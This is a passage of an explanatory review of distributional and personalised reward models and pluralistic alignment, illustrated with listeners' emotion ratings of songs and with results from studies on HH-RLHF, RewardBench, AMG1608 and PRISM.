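A mood predictor can learn the spread of listeners' ratings directly, but a reward model trained on comparisons has to infer any spread from the pattern of votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a way to do this, called distributional preference learning, in the same paper where they proved that pooled votes lead to a Borda count. They tested the method on language models.

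### Fitting distributions to votes

In the mean-and-variance version, the reward model gives each answer a mean score *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, which define a bell curve. The chance of somebody preferring A to B is the chance that a score drawn from A's curve is higher than one drawn from B's:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

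Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. The categorical version assigns probabilities to evenly spaced scores (ten in the experiments) and adds up the probabilities of the cases in which A's score is higher, counting a tie as half a win. Both versions use the same penalty as the Bradley-Terry model.

In the votes on the three songs, A tied with both B and C, but C always beat B. No set of single scores could reproduce these votes, but distributions can, provided A's is wide. For example, a model could give B a mean of 0 and C a mean of 0.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, and give A a mean of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.8. It would then predict that C almost always beats B, while A wins about 52% of its comparisons with B and 48% of those with C.

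However, the formula draws the two scores independently, as if different people had judged A and B, when one person judges both. Suppose every listener rates a remix of Song A 0.1 higher than the original, so that the remix's ratings are 0.9 and -0.7. All ten prefer the remix, but with the true means and standard deviations the formula predicts that only 54% would. If the two versions were compared only with each other, training would narrow both curves to fit the unanimous vote, and the curves would no longer show that listeners disagree about each version.

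### The experiment of 2023

Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons between chatbot answers. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in one part of the collection and the less harmful answer in the other. When a reward model is trained on both parts together, the standard an annotator applied is "hidden context", meaning information that affects the choice but isn't given to the model.

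At first the models could predict the labelling standard from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part tried to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then used 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour) to test reward models built on Llama 2. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer.

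| Model trained on both standards | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, using the 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, using the 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The 1% quantile is the score that 99% of the distribution exceeds. One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful answer a higher mean than the refusal but also a wider distribution, so the harmful answer had a lower 1% quantile.

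Both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when the researchers ranked answers by the mean, but better when they ranked by the low quantile. With the low quantile, the mean-and-variance model had 38 failures, compared with 47 for the ordinary model, a difference that could be due to chance. The categorical model had 25 failures, which is less likely to be due to chance.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also calculated *r*², the share of the variation in scores that lies between answers rather than within each answer's distribution. For the ratings of Songs A, B and C it would be about 0.01. The mean-and-variance model had an *r*² of 0.89 when trained on helpfulness alone, 0.77 on harmlessness alone and 0.53 on both, so it detected the conflict. The categorical model's values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the two models' values differ so much on the same data, the drop in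 *r*² when a model is trained on both is more informative than any single value. The conflict was an artificial one between two labelling standards, which is easier to detect than many small differences between people.

### Why comparisons don't fix the spread

Suppose A's mean is 1 higher than B's and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8. The square root of the summed variances is 1, so the predicted probability of a vote for A is Φ(1), or about 0.84. Doubling the means and standard deviations doubles both the difference in means and the square root, so the prediction is still 0.84. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every mean, leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. In the Bradley-Terry model, only adding a constant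 does this, because the model's noise has a fixed size.

Rescaling everything together does little harm, because the same answers still have the highest mean and the highest low quantile, and *r*² doesn't change. The problem is worse when annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, because the scale could then differ between prompts without changing any votes. A standard deviation of 2 on one prompt might represent no more disagreement than a standard deviation of 1 on another. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the related point that ordinary scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons.

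A single pair leaves even more open. Swapping the standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8 doesn't change the prediction either, so the votes can't show which of the two answers is more divisive. More pairs don't always help, as an example adapted from one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' proofs demonstrates:

| | Half the listeners rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | X, Y, Z | Z, Y, X |
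| Population 2 | Y, X, Z | Z, X, Y |

Every pair splits the vote evenly in both populations. But in the first, Y is everybody's second choice and X divides people, while in the second, X and Y swap roles. The votes therefore give a model no basis for assigning the wider distribution to X in the first case and to Y in the second. Asking each listener to rank all three would distinguish the two populations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites the general result that when annotators differ, recovering the distribution of their preferences requires rankings of three or more answers.

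### Adding coarse quality labels

Fang and colleagues keep the comparisons and add "anchor" labels, which mark an answer as poor, normal or good. In effect, each label records whether a score exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are -0.5 and 0.5. If 69% of judgements put an answer above the lower threshold and 31% put it above the upper one, its bell curve must have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the percentages are 84% and 16%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 0.5.

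This works only if the scores follow a bell curve. Half of Song A's ratings exceed -0.5, and the same half exceed 0.5. No bell curve has half its area above each of two different thresholds, so the fit keeps improving as the curve widens without limit.

Fang and colleagues trained models on datasets in which several judges had compared each pair of answers. The table shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, for three of the combinations of dataset and model size.

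| Model | MultiPref, 3 billion parameters | HelpSteer3, 3 billion | HelpSteer2, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 71.7% | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| Bell curve, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% | 88.2% |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.1% | 82.7% | 88.0% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% | 87.6% |

Without anchors, the extra parameter for the spread made little difference. Anchors helped a lot on MultiPref but not on HelpSteer2 with the larger model. They also didn't always help on a second test, made up of human preferences. After training on MultiPref, the smaller model with DeepSeek's anchors scored 58.2% on that test, compared with 59.3% for Bradley-Terry.

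The labels came from other AI models, not from people. One of them, Skywork, is a reward model that scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, so the new models may have improved by copying a better judge. The comparison doesn't include a Bradley-Terry model trained with the same labels, which would have tested this. Each source also gave each answer only one label, which contains no information about how people disagree. Fang and colleagues discarded the pairs on which the votes were tied. Their best evidence that anchors recover the spread is a simulation in which they drew the labels from known distributions.

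Music emotion data could supply anchors from people. For each AMG1608 clip, a researcher could count how many listeners rated it above each threshold, or fit a distribution to the ratings. Ratings include the magnitudes that comparisons lack, but they also bring back the listener effect, which comparisons cancel. If ten people have identical taste but some use only the top of the scale, they will seem to disagree about every song.

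### Diffusion reward models

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) does not fix the distribution's shape in advance. A language model first turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers. In training, a small network receives a score with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To score a new answer, the network starts with pure noise and removes it in steps until a score remains. Different starting noise leads to different scores, so 32 runs give a rough distribution, which can have any number of peaks.

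The case for this design depends on how often people's judgements form separate groups. In HelpSteer2, where annotators rated the helpfulness of answers from 0 to 4, Wang, He and colleagues found separated clusters in 28% of cases, and both low and high ratings in 24%. In MultiPref, annotators took opposite sides on 46% of pairs and formed separated clusters on 37%. On harmlessness, however, annotators agreed completely on 87% of pairs.

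Ratings from small panels can form clusters by chance. Suppose a population's ratings have a single peak, with 50% choosing 2, 20% each choosing 1 and 3, and 5% each choosing 0 and 4. If three people rate an answer, there is a 24% chance that at least one score between their lowest and highest ratings goes unused. The HelpSteer2 figure is therefore weak evidence that the wider population has two camps.

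The team tested whether the model's distributions resemble people's by comparing them with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. The baseline used the same histogram for every answer. Lower numbers are better.

| Rating and method | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness, one histogram for all | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
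| Correctness, diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness, one histogram for all | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

L1 is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions over all five ratings, and it can't exceed 2. A value of 0.907 means that about 45% of the probability is on the wrong ratings, although small panels account for some of that. The diffusion model beat the histogram on every measure for helpfulness, but on only one of three for correctness. The test didn't include a model that predicts a separate bell curve for each answer, so it doesn't show that the flexible shape caused the improvement.

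The model produced several peaks for 63% of the answers that had both low and high helpfulness ratings, and for 38% of the answers whose ratings were at most one point apart. Several peaks are therefore some evidence, but not proof, that people disagree about a particular answer.

These distributions came from a version trained on ratings. Another version was trained only on comparisons, so the team had to invent its scores, placing the preferred answer a fixed distance above the rejected one. This version therefore can't recover how strong each preference was.

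### Choosing with a distribution

A system that has a distribution for each song still needs a rule for picking one.

| Rule | Song A | Song B | Song C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mean minus 0.4 standard deviations | -0.32 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10% quantile | -0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 90% quantile | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |

Ranking by the mean ignores the spread the model predicts, so A and B tie. A café that wants to avoid annoying people would rank by a low quantile instead, while a service looking for somebody's next favourite song might use a high one, which puts A first.

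Low quantiles suit the jailbreak test, where an answer that is harmful by one standard shouldn't win by being helpful by the other. They can be a poor choice elsewhere, including in Siththaranjan and colleagues' example of the college admissions chatbot. Suppose that mentioning Pell Grants is worth -0.1 to 80% of students and 5 to the rest, and that not mentioning them is worth 0 to everyone. Mentioning the grants then has a higher mean than not mentioning them (0.92 against 0) but a lower 1% quantile (-0.1 against 0), so a chatbot that chose by that quantile would leave them out.

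The result flips if the students who need the grants are described as losing 5 when the chatbot stays silent, instead of gaining 5 when it speaks. Silence then has a 1% quantile of -5. Everybody would vote the same way under both descriptions, and the difference between the means would still be 0.92. A low-quantile rule depends on where each person's zero lies, which we can't learn from comparisons. An emotion scale with a marked neutral point gives at least some basis for deciding where zero lies.

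Small penalties for spread have had little effect. When Wang, He and colleagues ranked answers by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations instead of the mean alone, accuracy rose by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. Fang and colleagues also found that selecting by lower quantiles gave better answers, but they measured quality with another reward model.

Abstaining had a larger effect. When Wang, He and colleagues had their model skip the 30% of helpfulness comparisons in which the two distributions overlapped most, its accuracy was 88.1% on the rest, compared with 80.8% on all comparisons. They don't report how well an ordinary reward model would do if it skipped pairs with nearly equal scores. A music service that abstained on Song A could ask the listener what they were in the mood for.

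### Disagreement or ignorance

Abstaining also improved accuracy on mathematics problems. These have correct answers, so the overlap there presumably reflected the model's ignorance rather than a difference in values. An and Du describe distributional preference learning as treating differences between people as part of what a model should learn. That approach is appropriate for a wide distribution only if differences between people caused the width.

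One check is to train several copies of the model on different samples of the data. The total variance of their predictions is the average variance within each copy plus the variance of the copies' means:

| | Means of the copies | Standard deviation in each copy | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners disagree | all 0 | 0.8 | 0 + 0.64 = 0.64 |
| The model lacks data | half 0.8, half -0.8 | 0 | 0.64 + 0 = 0.64 |

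More data would make the copies agree more in the second case but wouldn't narrow the distributions in the first. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend their method to capture only the first kind of spread. A single trained network can still give a misleadingly narrow or wide distribution for an answer unlike any in its training data, and several copies can make the same mistake.

Missing information about a song can also look like disagreement among listeners. Suppose two songs differ only in their lyrics, which the model can't process, and everyone rates one 0.8 and the other -0.8. The model will predict that listeners split between 0.8 and -0.8 on both songs, even though they agree on each. Every copy of the model will make the same prediction, and more ratings won't correct it.

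Even when the spread comes from annotators, it can reflect lasting disagreement, wavering or a lack of preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous votes can't distinguish these cases, and they measure lasting disagreement by asking people twice. If votes on a comparison split evenly, two different people will disagree half the time. If the same person changes their answer 20% of the time when asked again, the gap of 30 percentage points is due to lasting differences between people. If individuals also change their answers half the time, there is no gap and no evidence of lasting disagreement. Letting people abstain then separates those who waver from those who have no preference.

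Saravanan and colleagues recommend averaging answers when people waver, personalising when disagreement lasts, and asking for more information or abstaining when many people have no preference. In their simulations, a rule that used only anonymous votes picked the right response about as often as chance, even with 512 votes per question. Repeated questions and an abstention option together made all three cases recognisable. Developers could collect this extra data for a small part of a dataset, but to personalise they would also need to know who gave each answer.

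## Models that learn each listener's judgement

A personal recommendation depends on knowing who gave which answer, and a distribution doesn't record that. Suppose Song D divides the ten listeners as evenly as Song A does. If the same five people love both songs, a playlist of A and D gives them two songs they love and gives the other five two songs they hate. If the five who love A hate D and the other five love D, everyone gets one song they love and one they hate. The two songs' distributions are the same in both cases. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to distributional preference learning, which can estimate how widely a reward varies between people but can't predict it for a particular user.

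A developer could train a separate model on each person's ratings, but few people rate enough songs. Most methods therefore train a model on many people's ratings first and then adapt it to each listener.

### Adapting a general model to one listener

In the acoustic emotion Gaussians model, each type of sound has its own bell curve on the valence-arousal plane. To personalise the model, Wang and colleagues move the centre of each curve towards one listener's ratings:

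$$\mu' = \frac{n}{n+b}\,m + \frac{b}{n+b}\,\mu$$

Here *μ* is the centre learned from everybody, and *m* is the average of this listener's ratings, weighted by the probability that each belongs to the curve. The effective number of ratings, *n*, is the sum of those probabilities, so four ratings that each have a probability of 0.5 count as two. The constant *b* sets how many ratings the general model counts as.

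Suppose a curve is centred on a valence of 0.4, and a listener's ratings for that type of sound average -0.6. If *n* and *b* are both 2, the new centre is halfway between, at -0.1. If *n* is 18 instead, the new centre is -0.5. When a listener hasn't rated any music of that type, *n* is 0 and the curve doesn't move.

The right value of *b* depends on how much of a rating is error. In the simplest case, with a single number to estimate for each person, the expected squared error of the estimate is lowest when *b* equals the error variance of one rating divided by the variance of lasting differences between people. If these variances are 0.15 and 0.25, *b* should be 0.6.

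Wang and colleagues set *b* to 0.01, so the general model counts for a hundredth of a rating. If ten ratings were spread evenly over 128 curves, each curve would have an effective number of about 0.08 ratings, and the listener's ratings would get a weight of 0.89 in each curve. The adapted model therefore follows a listener's answers very closely wherever it has any, including answers the listener would not repeat.

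They tested the method on 35 of AMG1608's most active listeners, after using six others to choose the settings. For each listener, they trained a general model on 600 clips the person had not rated. They then adapted it with 10, 20, 30, 40 and finally 50 of the person's ratings, and used it to predict their ratings of 50 other clips. Accuracy generally rose with the number of ratings. A rival method, which always took 70% of its prediction from a general model and 30% from a personal one, levelled off after about 20 ratings, perhaps because these fixed proportions prevented it from relying more on the personal model as ratings accumulated.

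Even after 50 ratings, the models explained little of the variation in a listener's answers. Some of that variation is impossible to predict. In Bruder and colleagues' study of voices, only about half the variation within one person's ratings was stable from week to week, so a perfect model of that person's taste would have had an *R*² of about 0.49. AMG1608's listeners rated each clip at most once, so nobody can calculate the corresponding limit for them.

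### Asking about disputed songs

Rating 50 songs takes time, and a listener's ratings of some songs are more informative than others. Active learning means choosing the most informative examples to label. In *Let's Agree to Disagree*, Gómez-Cañón, Cano and colleagues (2021) ask each listener about the songs on which other people disagree, because those songs should reveal most about how the listener differs from the crowd. They divide the valence-arousal plane into quadrants and calculate the entropy of a song's labels, which rises from 0 when everybody agrees to 1.39 when people split evenly among all four. A service using this rule would ask a new listener about Song A before Song C.

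The team trained models on DEAM and then adapted them to 46 AMG1608 listeners, ten songs at a time. The models predicted the quadrant each listener chose for other songs. With a neural network, asking about disputed songs gave an F1 score about 2 points higher (on a scale of 100) than asking about random songs. The advantage was about 1 point with logistic regression, which could be due to chance, and there was none with boosted decision trees. The network's average score was 48 and stopped improving after 20 to 30 songs. For some listeners it reached 70 or 80, while for others more ratings didn't help.

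The researchers compared the methods after 100 songs, which may be too late to see the benefit of choosing songs well. A listener with 150 ratings had only about 128 available for training, so any two selections of 100 shared at least 72 songs. Performance after the first ten songs would matter more to a service.

Asking about disputed songs is also risky. People may disagree about a song because it is ambiguous, in which case each of them might answer differently next week. The rule would then select the songs whose answers are least informative about a listener's lasting taste. Gómez-Cañón and colleagues mention unreliable annotators as a known problem for active learning, but their entropy measure can't distinguish an ambiguous song from one on which listeners have stable but different opinions.

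Some of the same researchers later built a dataset for this kind of work, *TROMPA-MER* (Gómez-Cañón, Gutiérrez-Páez and colleagues, 2022), with 4,721 annotations from 181 participants. It contains 1,161 excerpts, mostly from Latin America, the Middle East and West Africa, though 470 still had no labels. Participants chose a quadrant and an emotion word, added a word of their own in their native language, and recorded whether they knew and liked the music. They also gave reasons for their choices, such as a fast tempo or a memory. These reasons could help explain why a personal model fails, since a model given only the recording has no information about a listener's memories. About 85% of the participants were born in Europe, so the dataset mainly records how Europeans hear music from elsewhere.

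The team adapted 12 groups of models for each of 36 people with more than 80 annotations, one group for each combination of three algorithms and four ways of choosing songs. They counted a group as successfully personalised if its score tended to rise as it received more annotations. On average, 7.5 of the 12 groups passed. This test is lenient because it counts even the smallest gain, and a score that rose and fell at random would pass about half the time. But one of the three algorithms rarely passed, so the other two must have passed much more than half the time.

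The five participants with the most successful personalised models agreed with one another more than the five with the least successful ones. Perhaps they gave more careful answers, or perhaps their models, which started from other people's labels, needed less adjustment to fit them. If the second explanation is right, personalisation works worst for listeners with unusual taste, who need it most.

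### Adapting from a single song

Dynamic emotion recognition, which predicts a new value every half second, makes personal data even harder to collect. Twenty 30-second clips would require 1,200 labels. In *Personalized Dynamic Music Emotion Recognition with Dual-Scale Attention-Based Meta-Learning*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) adapt their model to a listener using one song.

Meta-learning trains a model to be easy to adapt. Zhang and colleagues repeat these steps for many annotators:

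1. Pick an annotator and one song that the person rated.
2. Adjust a copy of the model to fit those ratings.
3. Test the adjusted copy on 15 other songs rated by the same person.
4. Change the original model so that the adjustment in step 2 would have led to a smaller error in step 3.

A model that learns each listener's judgement needs training data that identifies the annotators. Zhang and colleagues couldn't use PMEmo at all for this, and could use only 1,000 of DEAM's 1,744 short excerpts because the other 744 lack annotator identities.

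The table shows how well several versions predicted individual annotators' curves in DEAM. Unlike the ordinary correlation, the concordance correlation also penalises errors in level and range.

| Version | Arousal, concordance | Arousal, correlation | Arousal, typical error | Valence, concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-learning, one annotator at a time | 0.377 | 0.541 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Meta-learning on average ratings | 0.357 | 0.533 | 0.236 | 0.080 |
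| Same network, no meta-learning, average ratings | 0.332 | 0.566 | 0.309 | 0.061 |
| Best earlier model | 0.232 | 0.478 | 0.342 | 0.035 |

For arousal, the new network beat the earlier model on both correlations even without meta-learning, and it accounts for most of the gain in concordance. Meta-learning accounts for most of the reduction in typical error but slightly lowered the ordinary correlation. With meta-learning, the network may therefore have learned mainly how high or low a person tends to place the marker (the listener effect), and little about when that person hears the music become more energetic. Valence remained very hard to predict in every version.

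Zhang and colleagues also asked 22 people to correct the predicted curves for one song. Each person then heard ten more songs and ranked four curves per song by how well they matched their own perception. For arousal, the personalised curves ranked highest, even above the dataset's labels. For valence, they ranked above the two other models' curves but not above the labels. These results are encouraging, but judging whether a curve looks right is easier than drawing one, and people might accept a range of plausible curves.

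### Reward models for individual users

Reward models can adapt to a person in much the same way. In Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning, a network summarises a few comparisons made by one user as a short list of numbers, *z*. The reward model then scores an answer using both the answer and *z*, and the Bradley-Terry formula applies as usual. The network learns to produce numbers that help predict the user's other choices, without being given meanings for them, while a second penalty keeps it from storing too much detail.

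The network produces a distribution over possible values of *z*, so it can represent uncertainty about a user and select the questions whose answers would reduce that uncertainty most. In a simulated robot task, this method needed half as many questions to reach the same performance.

For language, the researchers simulated two users from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers scored separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One user always preferred the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which they disagreed. With GPT-2 as the language model, variational preference learning predicted 75% of choices correctly, while an ordinary reward model and a distributional one were each right about 50% of the time. With four simulated users, the accuracy of variational preference learning fell to 61%, against 53% for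 the other two models. The test shows why a distribution isn't enough, but the simulated users were far more consistent than people are, and the researchers acknowledge that their method assumes a user's answers represent that user without noise.

*PAL* (2024) uses ideal points, which, as An and Du note, political scientists have long used to represent differing preferences. Each user has a point in a space and prefers whichever answer lies closer to it. This point is a weighted mix of a few prototypes that all users share. If one prototype lies at 0 on a scale of musical energy and another at 1, a listener with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has an ideal of 0.2. This listener would choose a song at 0.3 over one at 0.9, while a listener with an ideal of 0.8 would choose the one at 0.9. Ideal points suit listeners who want some energy but not too much.

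A simpler approach is to mix scores. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, train several reward functions on data from many people and give each user a personal set of weights:

$$r_i(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik} R_k(x)$$

Here *R*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) is the score that shared function *k* gives to item *x*, and *w*<sub>ik</sub> is user *i*'s weight for that function. A user's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. For a new user, the developer keeps the functions fixed and fits only the weights.

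Suppose one function scores Song A at 0.8 and another scores it at -0.8, while both score Song C at 0.1. If a listener's weights are *w* on the first function and 1 - *w* on the second, their score for A is 0.8*w* - 0.8(1 - *w*), or 1.6*w* - 0.8. Their score for C is 0.1 for any *w*.

| Weight on the first function | Score for A | Score for C | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 67% |
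| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 48% |
| 0 | -0.8 | 0.1 | 29% |

A listener prefers A once *w* exceeds about 0.56. Equal weights reproduce the average ratings, which put C ahead.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) allows negative weights. One function that favours Song A could then describe the song's fans with a positive weight and its critics with a negative one. With only positive weights, the developer needs a separate function for each group.

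Bose and colleagues compared the methods on PRISM and on a set of Reddit post summaries. The table shows how often each method predicted a user's choice correctly.

| Method | PRISM, known users | PRISM, new users | Reddit, known users | Reddit, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward model | 64.0% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 64.3% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.6% | 58.2% | 63.4% | 62.7% |
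| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% | 64.4% | 63.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% |

For new users, variational preference learning and PAL were less accurate than the pooled model, so a badly adapted model can be worse than one that ignores who the user is. LoRe did better in every column. Its gain on PRISM is surprisingly large given that each user supplied fewer than four examples on average. On the Reddit data, new users supplied 50 comparisons each, yet the gain was only 2.4 points. Bose and colleagues report that LoRe's accuracy for new users rose steadily as it received more examples, which suggests that the personal weights matter. Freedman cites other work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a user's weights.

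Using few weights limits how closely the model can fit a person's mistakes, but it can still fit them. If a new listener chooses Song A over Song C once, the weight that best fits this choice is 1, which describes the most enthusiastic fan possible, even if the person clicked on A by accident. Bose and colleagues' rule for fitting new users has no equivalent of *b* to keep the weights near the average until there is more evidence. A developer could add one and estimate a suitable value by asking some users the same questions twice.

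### Individuals or demographic groups

Grouping people by age, sex or nationality requires less data from each person, but the results for music are mixed. Gómez-Cañón and colleagues describe an early experiment in which models for groups based on sex, age or musical experience did no better than a general model, while models for individuals did much better. In their own earlier study of pop and rock excerpts, models trained only on labels from people who understood the lyrics consistently beat general ones.

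These findings may be compatible. Understanding the words directly affects what someone hears in a song, while age and sex are at best indirect clues. Bose and colleagues also point out that demographic categories hide differences among the people in them. With the 12:1 ratio that Yurdum and colleagues found for valence in popular songs, a listener's country would account for only about 8% of the variance between people's overall levels.

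A group average can still be a sensible first guess. A service has no ratings from someone who has just joined, so *n* is 0 and the adaptation formula returns the starting value, *μ*. That value could be the average for people who speak the same language, and the person's own ratings would gradually replace it. A fixed group model would keep treating the listener as typical of their group, even after many ratings showed otherwise.

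### Political songs in Colombia

A model that can predict what upsets a person may also reveal why. Gómez-Cañón, Lennie and colleagues (2022) studied this risk around Colombia's 2022 presidential election in *Polarization through Colombian not-so-popular music and algorithms*. They used songs associated with the left-wing guerrilla group FARC and songs by sympathisers of the right-wing paramilitary group AUC, and removed the vocals from some excerpts. Forty-nine Colombians each rated the emotions they felt in response to 30 excerpts. The researchers used questionnaires to classify 15 participants as left-leaning, 22 as centrist and 12 as right-leaning.

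The researchers trained a personal model for each participant and had it predict which of the 120 remaining excerpts would make that person feel bad. They randomly assigned participants to different kinds of model, including one based on lyrics and one that combined lyrics and sound. The table shows the average makeup of each listener's ten excerpts with the strongest negative predictions. The numbers of listeners were calculated from the published percentages and group sizes.

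| Listeners | Model | Number of listeners | AUC songs | FARC songs | No lyrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | Lyrics | 2 | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Left-leaning | Lyrics and sound | 5 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Right-leaning | Lyrics | 4 | 45% | 22.5% | 32.5% |
| Right-leaning | Lyrics and sound | 4 | 25% | 40% | 35% |

As expected, each side's combined models predicted more bad feelings from the other side's songs. But the lyrics models predicted that right-leaning listeners would respond worse to AUC songs, and the most striking figure, 65%, comes from only two people. The researchers conclude that there isn't strong evidence that the models captured political views. They had also expected people's valence ratings to depend on whether a song matched their politics, but the data didn't support this. Left-leaning participants tended to give both kinds of song low ratings.

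The study also can't show how accurate the predictions were, because the researchers used all the ratings for training and kept none for testing.

Gómez-Cañón and colleagues nevertheless warn that technology for regulating emotions could be used to manipulate them. They are concerned that a service could use people's emotional responses to keep them engaged or to polarise opinion, and that a personal model could disclose sensitive information. In their conclusion, they go further and write that models can push people towards negative emotions. Their experiment didn't test this, as it didn't measure whether recommendations changed how people felt over time or whether anyone's political views became more extreme. The concern about disclosure needs less evidence, because if a model can predict a person's reactions to political songs, somebody could guess that person's politics from its output.

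Personal models create a privacy problem that averages largely avoid, because a personal model has to link each listener's ratings. Removing names may not be enough, since the pattern of ratings can be revealing. In variational preference learning, the short lists of numbers formed separate clusters for Poddar and colleagues' two simulated types of user, so anyone with the lists could sort users by type without seeing their answers.

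LoRe's design would make some protection easier. Because everyone shares the same functions, a service could keep each person's weights on their own phone and delete them on request without retraining the rest. The shared functions would still reflect the choices of the people whose data trained them, and the service could learn a good deal about a person from the songs their phone requested.

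## Pluralistic answers to a disputed question

A service with a personal model of each listener can play Song A only to the people who love it. But a chatbot has no such model of a stranger who asks "Is Song A pleasant?", and a plain yes or no would be wrong for half the people who might be asking. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for an AI system to answer such a question.

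### Three forms of pluralism

Overton pluralism means presenting every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Steerable pluralism means adopting a viewpoint on request, such as that of a culture or a school of thought. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would give it.

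| Form | Reply to "Is Song A pleasant?" | What the system has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | "Some listeners find it very pleasant, and others very unpleasant." | Which answers have enough support |
| Steerable, asked to answer as a fan of the genre | "Yes, very," if fans of the genre are the ones who love it | How people with that viewpoint respond |
| Distributional | "Yes, very" half the time and "No, it's very unpleasant" the other half | The share of people who give each answer |

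For Song C all three replies would be "Yes, slightly", because the listeners agree.

If nine listeners in ten loved Song A, a distributional system would say yes 90% of the time. An Overton system would mention the tenth listener's view only if 10% counted as enough support, so somebody has to set a threshold. A steerable system would need a description that separates the listeners who loved the song from those who didn't. "Answer as a Korean listener" would probably separate them badly, since most disagreement about music is between listeners in the same country, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can lead to stereotyping.

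Anyone who claims that a system is pluralistic also has to specify whose answers it should match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example in which two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A model that reverses the two figures correctly predicts 50% for the whole population but is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group. A model could make the same mistake with Song A by predicting that its fans hate it and its critics love it.

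Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics. Only 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a real group of people as the standard. Four of these covered Overton pluralism, and none of the four tested it separately for countries or subgroups. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to write Overton answers, whereas an earlier system needed several community-specific models and another to summarise their output.

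### What ordinary training does to the range of answers

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that ordinary alignment training makes models less distributionally pluralistic. They compared several language models, before and after such training, with survey answers from the United States, Japan and Germany. Every model moved away from the answers of all three countries after training. The Jensen-Shannon distance from the American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-3 moved closer to people's answers, while the other models moved away.

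Lake et al. (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, offer a less worrying interpretation. They found that trained models tend to write longer answers that combine what the original model would spread over several shorter ones. Much of the apparent loss of diversity came from combining answers in this way and from removing unhelpful material. The two findings are compatible, because a model answering a multiple-choice survey has no room to present several views. Both studies used older models, so their figures may not apply to current systems.

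### One song for everybody

A café can't give an Overton answer, because it has to choose one song to play. If its owner treats the ten listeners' ratings as rewards, song C still has the highest mean. C also wins if the owner compares songs by the worst-off group's ratings. With headphones, the five fans could hear A while the others heard C, and the average would rise to (0.8 + 0.1)/2, or 0.45, without making anybody worse off.

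The mean and the worst-off rule can disagree. Suppose the five critics disliked Song A only slightly and rated it -0.1. Its mean would be 0.35, well above Song C's, but the critics would still be better off with C. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules between these extremes:

$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Here *u*<sub>i</sub> is person *i*'s reward, which must be positive, and *α* sets how much extra weight low rewards get. An *α* of 0 gives the mean. The formula is undefined when *α* is 1, so the geometric mean replaces it there. As *α* grows, the result approaches the lowest reward. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the milder version of Song A gets 0.9 from its fans and 0.45 from its critics, and Song C gets 0.55 from everybody.

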